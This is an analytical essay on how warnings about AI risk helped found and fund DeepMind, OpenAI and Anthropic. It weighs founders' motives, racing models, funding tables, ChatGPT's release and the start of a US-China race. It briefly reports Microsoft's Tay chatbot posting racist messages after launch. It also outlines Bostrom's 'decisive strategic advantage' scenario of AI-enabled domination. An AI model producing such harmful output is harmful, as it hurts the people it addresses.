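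The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster probably makes the race look safer than it is, because AI labs train and use powerful systems long before anyone has won. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, competitors in the model generally took less care, because each bore the full burden of its own precautions while its rival shared the benefit.

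In the original model, a race is most dangerous when the competitors are equally capable, because neither can take any care without falling behind. Stafford and colleagues found that a close race can instead be safer than an uneven one when states keep learning. A bitter rival that is somewhat behind may take large risks with a technology it barely understands, but once it catches up it can get the same performance more safely. A warning that spurs a lagging country to catch up could therefore raise or lower the risk.

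Competitors may also make agreements, which the original model does not allow. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which a state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside authority to enforce it, but it does not work in every race.

Companies might also hold back for selfish reasons. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can make firms release AI too early, but can also make them wait to learn from a rival's experiments. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that once a market exceeds a certain size, firms will race even when they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on whether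 the market is above or below that size. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, so it could matter whether investors who respond to a warning fund an existing lab or a new one.

Persuading all competitors instead of just one makes an especially large difference in a model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). The model covers the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When three labs race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power the labs spend on making AI more capable would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from another group's scenario.

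If only one lab follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partly and most of the benefit disappears. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Gan thinks the audits could reduce the risk, but in the model the labs race as fast as before.

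## Did warnings about AI help to found and fund the leading labs?

Warnings about AI helped to found and fund several of the leading labs. Models of AI races mostly take the number of competitors as given, so they leave out this effect. A man who was warning about AI introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major investor. OpenAI's founders wanted a safer rival to Google, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they did not trust it to be careful enough. People who feared AI also supplied much of the early money, though far less than the labs have since raised from ordinary investors.

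Founders tend to describe their motives favorably, so what they wrote and did at the time is better evidence than what they said years later, especially in court.

### DeepMind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, at first wanted to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and in 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute to do so. He soon decided that such a machine would probably be disastrous unless someone first worked out how to make it safe. Shane Legg, a computer scientist, heard him speak in 2000 and later said that Yudkowsky had drawn his attention to the danger.

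Legg met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist, at a lecture on AI safety, according to Mounk's interview *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. In 2010 the two were looking for money to build AGI, and they went to the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel, according to a blogger's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's history of DeepMind.

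Hassabis had prepared for a year to meet Thiel and planned to win him over by talking about chess. Thiel and his venture capital firm agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time), according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with more than 80 people.

Yudkowsky's role as go-between is therefore well documented, but it is less clear that Thiel invested out of fear of AI. He already donated to Yudkowsky's institute, so he knew the arguments. But he also liked investments that others had overlooked, and hardly anyone was funding AGI in 2010. By late 2012 he was unwilling to invest more, partly because he thought AI had become too fashionable. He seems to have been more interested in finding an undervalued investment than in preventing a catastrophe.

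The founders took the danger seriously and, according to Metz and colleagues, thought their understanding of the risks made them uniquely able to protect the world. Legg raised the risks with DeepMind job applicants to see how they reacted. He told TIME that many found such talk "completely bonkers", so in those years it must have put off some recruits as well as attracting others.

A warning from Hassabis also led Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, to invest in DeepMind. Around 2012, Musk told Hassabis over lunch that he planned to colonize Mars, partly as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested to be closer to the technology. He then boasted about his stake to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, which helped bring DeepMind to Google's attention.

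Google bought DeepMind for $650 million. The lab's founders had demanded a ban on military uses and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered them more money but refused those conditions, so they turned it down. Their willingness to give up money is good evidence that they meant what they said about safety. But the sale to Google also put one of the strongest AI teams in the world inside one of the richest companies.

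### OpenAI

By early 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, had written on his blog that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He also used the blog to recommend *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, which Musk had recommended the year before.

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should therefore develop it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Physicists made a similar argument to Roosevelt about Germany in 1939.

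Altman's email to Musk, later an exhibit in a lawsuit between them, shows that worries about AI were part of the argument for founding OpenAI from the start. It does not prove that Altman was sincere, since he was writing to a very rich man who he knew was afraid of AI.

In June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". They had also been discussing a public letter about regulating AI. Altman suggested waiting until the lab was under way, then releasing the letter with a message about the constraints the world needed. Musk replied that he agreed with everything. So the new lab, itself a response to the danger, delayed a call for regulation at least for a while.

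Musk tells a different story about OpenAI's origin. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit, he testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk said OpenAI exists "because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'" for caring more about humans, as quoted in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*.

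The dates do not fit the story well. Metz and colleagues place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, weeks after he had agreed to Altman's plan. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates it to 2013, which would make the story possible. Either way, Page's attitude may have strengthened Musk's resolve, but the emails show that Altman proposed the lab.

On 14 August 2015 DeepMind's new ethics board held its first meeting, at SpaceX. Musk and Reid Hoffman, both early backers of OpenAI, attended as members. In December Musk and Altman announced OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was furious, because he had shared DeepMind's plans in good faith and thought they had been used against him. Musk had already agreed to a rival lab in June, so the idea could not have come from the meeting, but he sat on DeepMind's ethics board while he was planning a competitor.

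Hassabis had hoped that the best researchers would work together on a single careful project. The founding of OpenAI ended that hope and gave DeepMind a reason to hurry. The *Book Review* dates the real start of the AI race to this moment. A single project under Google would have had its own dangers, particularly if Musk described Page's views accurately.

#### Fear of the rival

Much of the founders' fear was about who would control AGI, a different danger from nobody controlling it. In February 2016 Musk complained that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind win would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever later wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared his worry that Hassabis could create one. In Armstrong and colleagues' racing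 model, such a belief raises enmity, which makes cutting precautions more tempting.

Musk also told his colleagues that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", in an email that OpenAI has published. He thought DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and he wanted the new lab to show something significant within six to nine months. American officials followed the same rule about competitors during the missile gap. Overestimating competitors is safe if a lab responds by taking more care, but speeding up in response may start the race that the lab feared.

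OpenAI's founders heard early on that their plan to publish its work might increase the risk to the world. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court exhibits emailed Musk that the plan was "actually very dangerous" and linked to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Sutskever answered that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AGI, and that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup".

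The sense of mission helped OpenAI recruit. It paid its founding researchers $275,000 a year plus a small stake in Y Combinator. Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million, according to an email from Brockman. On the day of the launch, with DeepMind preparing counteroffers, Altman reported that recruits were saying DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. The recruits may have been thinking more of benefits to humanity than of extinction, but the promise of a more responsible lab brought in people OpenAI could not have won from Google and Facebook on pay.

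#### What Musk and Altman said in court

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit. In April 2026 he told the jury that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026). He also said he had met President Obama in 2015 because he "really just wanted to warn him about AI", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* adds that he focused more on AI after his talks with Obama and with Google failed to address the risks. If so, OpenAI was partly a response to warnings that others had ignored.

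Altman testified on 12 May. Musk was asking the court to remove him from OpenAI's leadership, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Altman denied stealing a charity and argued that only a for-profit structure could have raised the money OpenAI needed.

Both men had a lot to gain from appearing to care about safety, and the lawyers disputed how much Musk really cared. He conceded that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit. But evidence filed before the trial supports what their accounts have in common. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the evidence shows they decided in 2015 to build AI more safely and responsibly than Google and Facebook.

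### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

OpenAI's staff soon repeated the pattern. Dario Amodei, who led the work on its 2020 language model GPT-3, had worried about AI since before OpenAI existed. In 2017 he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise on policy. Hedley suggested that OpenAI could avert a catastrophic arms race by building a coalition of labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win.

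Amodei and others tried to persuade the board to remove Altman, according to five people who spoke to Metz and colleagues. When that failed they left, and in 2021 a group of about 15 started Anthropic. Metz and colleagues trace the break to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, which Amodei thought was making the lab too commercial. Amodei denied this in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, saying that he had no objection to selling AI and had helped to commercialize GPT-3, and that the dispute was about how to do it and whether he could trust the leadership. In both accounts, Anthropic was a response to fears about safety, but they differ on whether its founders thought commercial pressure was itself the danger.

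Mallaby writes in his book that OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in November 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot. Anthropic did have one but was holding it back out of caution. ChatGPT's success ended the caution that most labs had shown about releasing their models, and Hassabis told Mallaby a few months later that it was now "wartime". So Anthropic, whose founders had wanted to be more careful, may have hastened the industry's least careful period up to that point.

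Musk left OpenAI in 2018 after failing to take control of it. In March 2023, about two weeks after registering xAI, he signed an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A call to pause from someone who has just entered the race and is behind will naturally make the leaders suspicious. Musk argued that xAI would be safe because an AI as curious as possible about the universe would find humans interesting and want to keep them around, but few safety researchers found this convincing.

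Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, about six months after he and other board members briefly removed Altman. He had led OpenAI's efforts to develop AGI, but ChatGPT set off a rush for money that he could no longer control, according to book excerpts reported by Fortune (2025). He and two partners started Safe Superintelligence, which promised to build only safe superintelligence and to stay out of the commercial race until it had done so. The company raised $1 billion within three months.

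Mallaby calls the early rivalry between OpenAI and DeepMind "a competitive safety thing". In his interview with Mounk, he points out that the founders of each new lab thought they would be safer than the existing ones. He does not think they were lying, and compares them to other people who are both excited and frightened by a technology and go ahead anyway.

A less flattering explanation is that ambitious people want to do the most important thing in the world and tend to believe they will do it better than anyone else. If Page had been as worried as Musk, Musk might have found another reason to start a lab. There is little evidence of interest in joining an existing lab and making it safer, except among the people who later left OpenAI, who tried for years. The two explanations are compatible. A warning could give ambitious people a respectable reason to do what they already wanted to do,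 and could also help persuade recruits and donors who had no such ambition.

### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anybody took the idea seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

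The tweet was partly a joke at the expense of a fierce critic, so it shouldn't be relied on too much. Its claim about DeepMind is correct. Altman is in a good position to know why he started OpenAI, though the 2015 emails are about Google and don't mention Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's influence probably came largely through Bostrom's book, which drew on his work.

"More than anyone else" is much harder to defend, because Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu did not need Yudkowsky to tell them that AI was important. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto showed how well a neural network could recognize everyday objects. Google paid $44 million to hire the three of them after an auction in which Microsoft and Baidu also bid.

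Yudkowsky has harshly criticized what the founders did with his ideas. He has written that OpenAI's launch did enormous damage to humanity's chances of survival because it destroyed an emerging spirit of cooperation among AI developers. Some people who share his fears also blame the community around him. One commenter, replying to a post by Akash on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers), wrote that "the AI Safety community has created the AGI race", leaving "counterfactuals and uncertainties aside". Those counterfactuals matter a lot, because the charge depends on whether similar labs would have appeared anyway.

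### Money from people who feared AI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that spends heavily on reducing catastrophic risks, granted it $30 million in 2017. OpenAI has said that as a nonprofit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, so these two donors supplied roughly half of its donations.

Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI mainly to gain influence over it. It said at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, not from the research its money would pay for. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board. In November 2023 the board, whose members had changed, dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, but investors and employees forced it to take him back within five days. By then OpenAI had taken billions of dollars from Microsoft,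 and its early funders could not control it.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also worries about AI, invested in labs hoping to keep a voice in how they handled safety. His fund invested in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds, which gave it about 1% of the company, and he led Anthropic's first round in 2021. By 2023 he had doubts about this approach. He told the news site Semafor that it was great to have a lab that focused on safety, but that creating one was also "proliferation", and he signed the letter calling for a pause.

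The table compares early money from people with a known fear of AI to some later investments.

| Year | Main source | Lab | Amount | Known fear of AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Thiel and his firm | DeepMind | $2.25 million | Unclear |
| From 2015 | Musk | OpenAI | $38 million | Yes |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million | Yes |
| 2019 | Microsoft | OpenAI | $1 billion | No |
| 2021 | Tallinn and others | Anthropic | $124 million | Yes |
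| 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried and others | Anthropic | $580 million | Yes |
| 2023 | Amazon and Google | Anthropic | $6 billion | No |

Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed later in 2022, was a prominent effective altruist and a major funder of work on AI risk.

Money from people who feared AI was thus most important at the beginning. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, was about 15 times as large as the gifts from Musk and Open Philanthropy together, but without those gifts OpenAI might not have lasted long enough to receive it. Anthropic was in a stronger position because its founders had already built GPT-3, so some ordinary investors might have backed them at once.

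### Is talk of danger a sales pitch?

The founders and donors in these cases mostly seem to have believed the warnings. A more cynical theory, that AI companies warn about extinction to make their products look powerful, became popular again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, said he agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at over 10%.

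In the best version of the theory, the people giving the warnings can be sincere. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, writes in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that "it can be *both* alarmist and advertising." He thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speakers intend this. The companies need enormous sums for a technology whose profits are still speculative, so they have to convince people that it will be the most powerful ever made. An investor who hears that a program might wipe out civilization will probably assume that it can also do commercially useful work.

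TechCrunch journalist Kirsten Korosec said in a discussion that a grave risk would normally lower a company's value, but that investors in the current market may take danger as a sign that the company is ahead. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarized the discussion in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). Paris Marx, a critic of the technology industry, similarly argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue AI win publicity and impress investors.

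*AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Richard Seymour, Jacobin, 2026) calls the warnings "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He thinks the risk is used to justify building AI, because people who consider themselves conscientious conclude that they must build it before somebody worse does. This describes the founding of OpenAI fairly well. Seymour also thinks the danger is a fantasy, since he believes language models have no goals of their own, but the pattern he describes would exist even if the danger were real.

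Scott Alexander, whose essay had reached Musk in 2016, answered the cynics in October 2026 with *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He considers their theory clearly false and argues that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and several people have given up large amounts of company stock to do the same. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it.

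Alexander also shows that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. He did not work in the technology industry at the time, and OpenAI was not founded until two years later. In July 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that labs might neglect safety in an arms race and that he hoped they could be made to cooperate. He did not start his own company until 2021, so it is very unlikely that he meant these warnings as a sales pitch for it.

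Finally, Alexander thinks that such a plot would be very stupid, because warning the public that a product may kill everyone is likely to make governments restrict it. Serazio himself notes that AI is already deeply unpopular.

This is a strong case that Amodei is sincere, and it applies to Legg too. It is weaker for Altman, whose public warnings began only months before he proposed a lab to Musk. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the publicity-stunt story was "demonstrably false", but he acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

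But Alexander's evidence about motives doesn't refute Serazio and Seymour's claim about effects, because a sincere warning can still attract money. Hassabis did not need to exaggerate when he told Musk that machines might follow him to Mars, and Musk invested soon afterwards. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy paid because they believed the warnings, and would have been less likely to pay someone they thought was bluffing.

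It is harder to show that warnings attract investors who are not afraid of AI. Safe Superintelligence looks like the best example, since it raised $1 billion with no product and a pitch based on safety. But its co-founder Ilya Sutskever was one of the most famous AI researchers in the world, and investors might have given him the money to build almost anything. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner also attracted investors to a fund after writing a widely read essay on AGI, though the essay predicted enormous progress as well as danger.

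Neither Serazio nor Seymour offers evidence from investors, and some of Serazio's own research is evidence against their claim. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found that they were about efficiency and helping entrepreneurs. If talk of extinction sold the product, the commercials would probably include some of it. The companies could be giving investors a different message. But the largest investments came after GPT-3 and ChatGPT had shown what the technology could do, when investors could try the product and had less need to infer its power from a warning. A frightening account of what AGI might become was more likely to influence investors in 2010, when there was nothing to try.

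## Would those labs have appeared anyway?

Some similar labs would probably have appeared anyway, but later and with different people in charge. The founding stories show that warnings helped to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not how much difference the warnings made. If Thiel had turned DeepMind's founders down, somebody else might have funded them, or Google might have built a similar lab from its own staff. According to this replaceability argument, an action that someone else would soon have taken matters only because it came earlier or because the other person would have done it differently. Wellerstein reasons in the same way when he argues that the atomic bomb did not depend on Einstein's letter.

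### Why the warnings may have changed little

Modern AI grew mostly out of work by people who were not trying to prevent extinction. Demand for video games had made graphics chips cheap, and in 2012 Hinton and two of his students trained an image-recognition network on two gaming cards in about six days. In a competition that year, the network's top five labels left out the correct one for about 15% of the test images, compared with 26% for the next best entry.

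Google had started its own neural network project the year before. In 2012 its researchers showed a network that could recognize a cat. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, remembers the demonstration as his first "feeling the AGI moment", according to PPC Land. Facebook opened an AI lab in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity.

In 2017 eight Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and nearly all later language models. Pichai said the research teams behind it were "guided by solving product problems" such as translation and speech recognition. Google soon used transformers to improve its search results. So one of the most important inventions in AI came from a company that wanted better products, and would have wanted them even if nobody had warned about superintelligence.

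The falling price of computing also limits how long a delay could have lasted. The amount of computing that a dollar buys on a graphics chip has doubled roughly every two and a half years since the mid-2000s. If people who believed in AGI would pay four times as much for an experiment as ordinary investors would, the ordinary investors could have afforded the same experiment about five years later. If the believers would pay sixteen times as much, the delay would still be only about ten years.

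### Why they may have changed a lot

That calculation assumes ordinary investors would have known which experiment to fund. Hassabis told Fortune that when DeepMind started in 2010, "nobody was talking about AI". He was exaggerating, and by late 2012 Thiel already found AI too fashionable. But without an unusual backer, DeepMind's founders might have started two or three years later, or given up and taken jobs at Google.

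Large companies' use of the technology they already had is better evidence. Google mostly used transformers to improve existing products. Around 2017 Pichai sounded short-sighted about AI's potential in his dealings with Hassabis, according to the *Book Review* of Mallaby's history. Hassabis had earlier turned down Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg partly because Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

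Even DeepMind fell behind for a while. Its leaders disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force and underestimated how much language models would improve as they grew. OpenAI made GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Without OpenAI, that experiment might have waited until somebody else was willing to spend millions of dollars on a program that predicts text.

The post *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* argues more generally that people who believed in AGI, rather than financial incentives or rivalry between states, were responsible for most of the progress towards it. It also argues that no major organization outside the three labs had a solid plan for building AGI.

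Later events seem to count against this. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* reports that companies now match each other's breakthroughs within months and that the lead has changed hands many times. Mallaby told Axios that he was surprised by how effectively Google had fought back, and its Gemini model eventually forced OpenAI into an emergency effort to keep up (Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026)). But copying a method that works is much easier than being the first to spend a fortune on one that may not. Google also fought back with DeepMind, which owed its start partly to people who feared AI.

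Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone, an organization that supports people working on AI safety. In *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* (2023), he wrote that ideas from this community had played a "pretty substantial role" in the founding of all three labs. He thought the community probably had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", and he would have preferred a world without the labs, though he was very unsure. Lightcone closed an office that cost $70,000 a month in rent, partly because he had come to doubt that helping the field grow was good for the world.

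Other people who worry about AI have guessed that the community brought AGI forward by a few months to about five years, and a few have suggested more than ten. Nobody has derived these figures from data.

The effects of starting a lab early also depend on what limits progress. If the main limit is how much computing people can afford, a lab that starts five years early mostly produces weak systems sooner, and AGI arrives at about the same time as it would have otherwise. Researchers then get more time to study systems like GPT-3 before anyone builds something more dangerous. If the main limit is ideas that people have to find and test one after another, starting five years early could bring AGI forward by almost five years. A late start could make the final stage more abrupt, because developers could scale up quickly on chips that had become cheap in the meantime.

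### What ChatGPT's release changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, and had shown the public a limited version that May. Sundar Pichai, Google's CEO, said the internal version was "a lot more toxic" and that Google may have had a higher standard for what it would release. Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, said Google was afraid of bad publicity, according to Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*. People at Google remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016.

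Google's caution did not last. A chatbot that answered questions directly could have made its search business irrelevant. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reports that managers declared a "code red" and Pichai moved teams onto AI. In March 2023 Google opened a waiting list for its own chatbot, Bard, even though a factual error in a public demonstration had reduced the company's market value by $100 billion (Fortune (2023)). Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and China's technology companies hurried to build chatbots too.

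Hassabis, who had wanted to keep AI in the lab for longer, has said that every major lab had an equivalent system and that OpenAI was the first to release one, according to The Times of India's *Google AI CEO Demis Hassabi on how ChatGPT 'launch' in November 2022*.

ChatGPT's release fairly clearly made Google move faster. But Pichai said in 2025 that without it Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (NDTV). He had an obvious reason to make Google look less far behind. Still, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI division, also says Google nearly released LaMDA before ChatGPT came out (ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT*).

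Releasing a chatbot a few months earlier does not bring AGI forward by the same amount. In January 2023, Habryka and Paul Christiano tried to estimate the difference as they argued in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post by Christiano, who had left OpenAI two years earlier. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI on people's judgements of its answers, and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT.

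Habryka guessed that ChatGPT's release was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, because it set Google and Microsoft against each other. Christiano thought this was far too high. He argued that people had underestimated language models and would have realized this anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT.

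Christiano also objected that many other events had mattered, including Microsoft's decision to invest in OpenAI and Google's decision not to build larger language models early on. If each had such a large effect, he argued, the effects would add up to much more than the whole variation in AI investment. But independent effects partly cancel out. If 100 independent events each raise or lower investment by $10 billion, the typical size of their combined effect is √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion, rather than $1 trillion. So this objection does not rule out Habryka's figure.

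Even $10 billion was 2–5% of an estimated total of $200–500 billion, and Christiano thought an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by only one or two weeks. He guessed that the release brought AGI forward by one to four weeks overall. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected more of the new money to go directly towards AGI and saw a small chance that the release had made the race much worse.

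Neither of them could know what Google and Microsoft would otherwise have spent. Google's annual capital spending has since risen from $30 billion to about $180 billion, according to PPC Land. Habryka's figure was too low if ChatGPT's release caused even a tenth of that increase, and too high if GPT-4 would have led to the same spending a few months later.

The release also alerted people who had not been paying attention to AI. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) argues that OpenAI had reduced the risk of human extinction on the whole, mainly because its products were helpful enough and made enough mistakes for the public to have a concrete debate about AI. If governments started work on regulation a few months sooner as a result, this could make up for some of the lost time.

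### Are careful founders worth the cost?

By helping to start these labs, warnings may have brought AGI forward, added competitors and put different people in charge. If AGI arrives earlier, there is less time to prepare, and in most models of AI races, developers take less care when there is an extra competitor. Having different people in charge, however, could lower the risk.

If AGI was coming anyway, a trading firm or the advertising business of Google or Facebook might have built it. Without the warnings, engineers might have treated dangerous behaviour as an ordinary software fault and fixed each case after it happened. Instead, the founders of several leading labs thought about catastrophe before they had a product, and they hired safety researchers early. Someone who accepts this argument could think that was worth losing a few years.

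ChatGPT's release doesn't fit this view well. Google held its chatbot back because it feared embarrassment, while OpenAI released one first, even though its founders feared human extinction and had wanted to be more careful than Google. However, fear of embarrassment offers less protection against a danger that doesn't show up in a demonstration.

Habryka objected more generally that Anthropic's plan depends on trusting its leaders. He described the plan as "we are the good guys", meaning that the leaders expect to be more careful than others once AI becomes really dangerous. He did not think such a plan was bound to fail, but he did not feel able to judge the leaders' character. Without trust in them, he wrote, Anthropic was just another player in an arms race.

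#### Yudkowsky's verdict

Yudkowsky is much harsher. He blames OpenAI's launch for ending cooperation among AI developers, and in 2021 he wrote that the launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He added that the net impact of its founders' lives was their share of this damage "plus a rounding error".

Yudkowsky also thought the founders had misunderstood the danger. In a remark collected by Quotewise, he says they worried about secret elites getting AI when the real problem was that "nobody knows how to build the thing". Giving more people access to AI might help with the first problem but would make the second worse.

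People who discussed the verdict in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* disagreed about whether there had been much cooperation to destroy. One doubted that the cooperation would have lasted six years even without OpenAI. Another pointed out that countries barely manage to cooperate on nuclear weapons and carbon emissions, and thought cooperating on AI would be harder because it was cheaper to develop, changed faster and offered a larger advantage.

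A third commenter largely agreed with Yudkowsky, arguing that OpenAI had turned one leading lab into two and that its publications had drawn in money and competitors by showing everyone that larger language models worked better. But the commenter admitted that more labs would plausibly have appeared before the most dangerous period anyway. The commenter also would have blamed DeepMind just as much if it had been the second lab.

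Some people also argued that OpenAI had given the world more time between learning what AGI might look like and having to deal with it. DeepMind had far more money, so if it had built GPT-3 first, it could have scaled the model up faster.

The disagreement about OpenAI is partly about how much careful leaders help. In 2025 Yudkowsky called its management "noticeably worse than the pack" and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but added, "None of this makes a difference" (Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks*). If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, careful leaders will fail too, and the lost time is what matters. But if testing, monitoring and slow releases would prevent most disasters, careful leaders could make up for several lost years. People who agree on everything that has happened since 2010 could therefore still disagree about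 whether the warnings did harm.

### How an estimate could be made

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would have been 20% if nobody had warned about AI. The warnings bring AGI forward by two years, and each lost year adds two percentage points. They also create one more competitor, which adds three, so the risk rises to 27%. But the new labs' founders care about safety, and better practice at the leading labs cuts the risk by a quarter, to about 20%, almost the same as without the warnings. Overall, the warnings reduce the risk if better practice cuts it by more than about 26%, and increase it otherwise.

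The table shows how the result changes with the same invented numbers if the warnings had less effect on timing and competition.

| What the warnings changed, apart from safety practice | Risk without better practice | Risk with better practice |
|---|---|---|
| AGI came two years earlier, with one more competitor | 27% | 20% |
| AGI came three months earlier, with one more competitor | 23.5% | 18% |
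| Nothing, because as many labs would have appeared at the same time | 20% | 15% |

People often use the replaceability argument to show that warnings did not matter. In the last row, however, it makes the warnings look very beneficial, because the labs would have appeared anyway and the warnings only made them safer. This holds only if the founders who would otherwise have started the labs would have been less careful. If they would have been equally careful, the risk is 20% with or without the warnings.

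Nobody has measured any of the important inputs. The number of years lost is a guess, and the harm from losing a year depends on what researchers and governments would have done with it. Outsiders can compare the labs' safety policies and test results, but nobody knows how to turn these into a probability of catastrophe, or what policies other labs would have adopted had they existed.

The inputs also affect each other. In the first row, if pressure from the extra competitor halved the benefit of better practice, the risk would be about 24%, and the warnings would have done harm.

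## Did warnings help to start a race between the United States and China?

Washington fears China as a rival in AI, much as OpenAI's founders feared Google. Warnings about AI probably helped turn an older contest between the United States and China into an American effort to reach AGI first. The warnings did not start that contest, and there is little public sign that they have set off a similar effort in China.

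### Why danger can be a reason to race

People who want the United States to race usually believe that whoever builds AGI first will gain a lasting advantage. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". The argument is that once AI systems can do AI research, they will improve faster and faster, so a lead of a few months will grow. The leader would then use its AI to develop weapons, cyberattacks and missile defences good enough to disarm even a nuclear power with little harm to itself. Advocates of racing seldom use Bostrom's term. Amodei, for example, wrote of "robust military superiority" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, as *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes.

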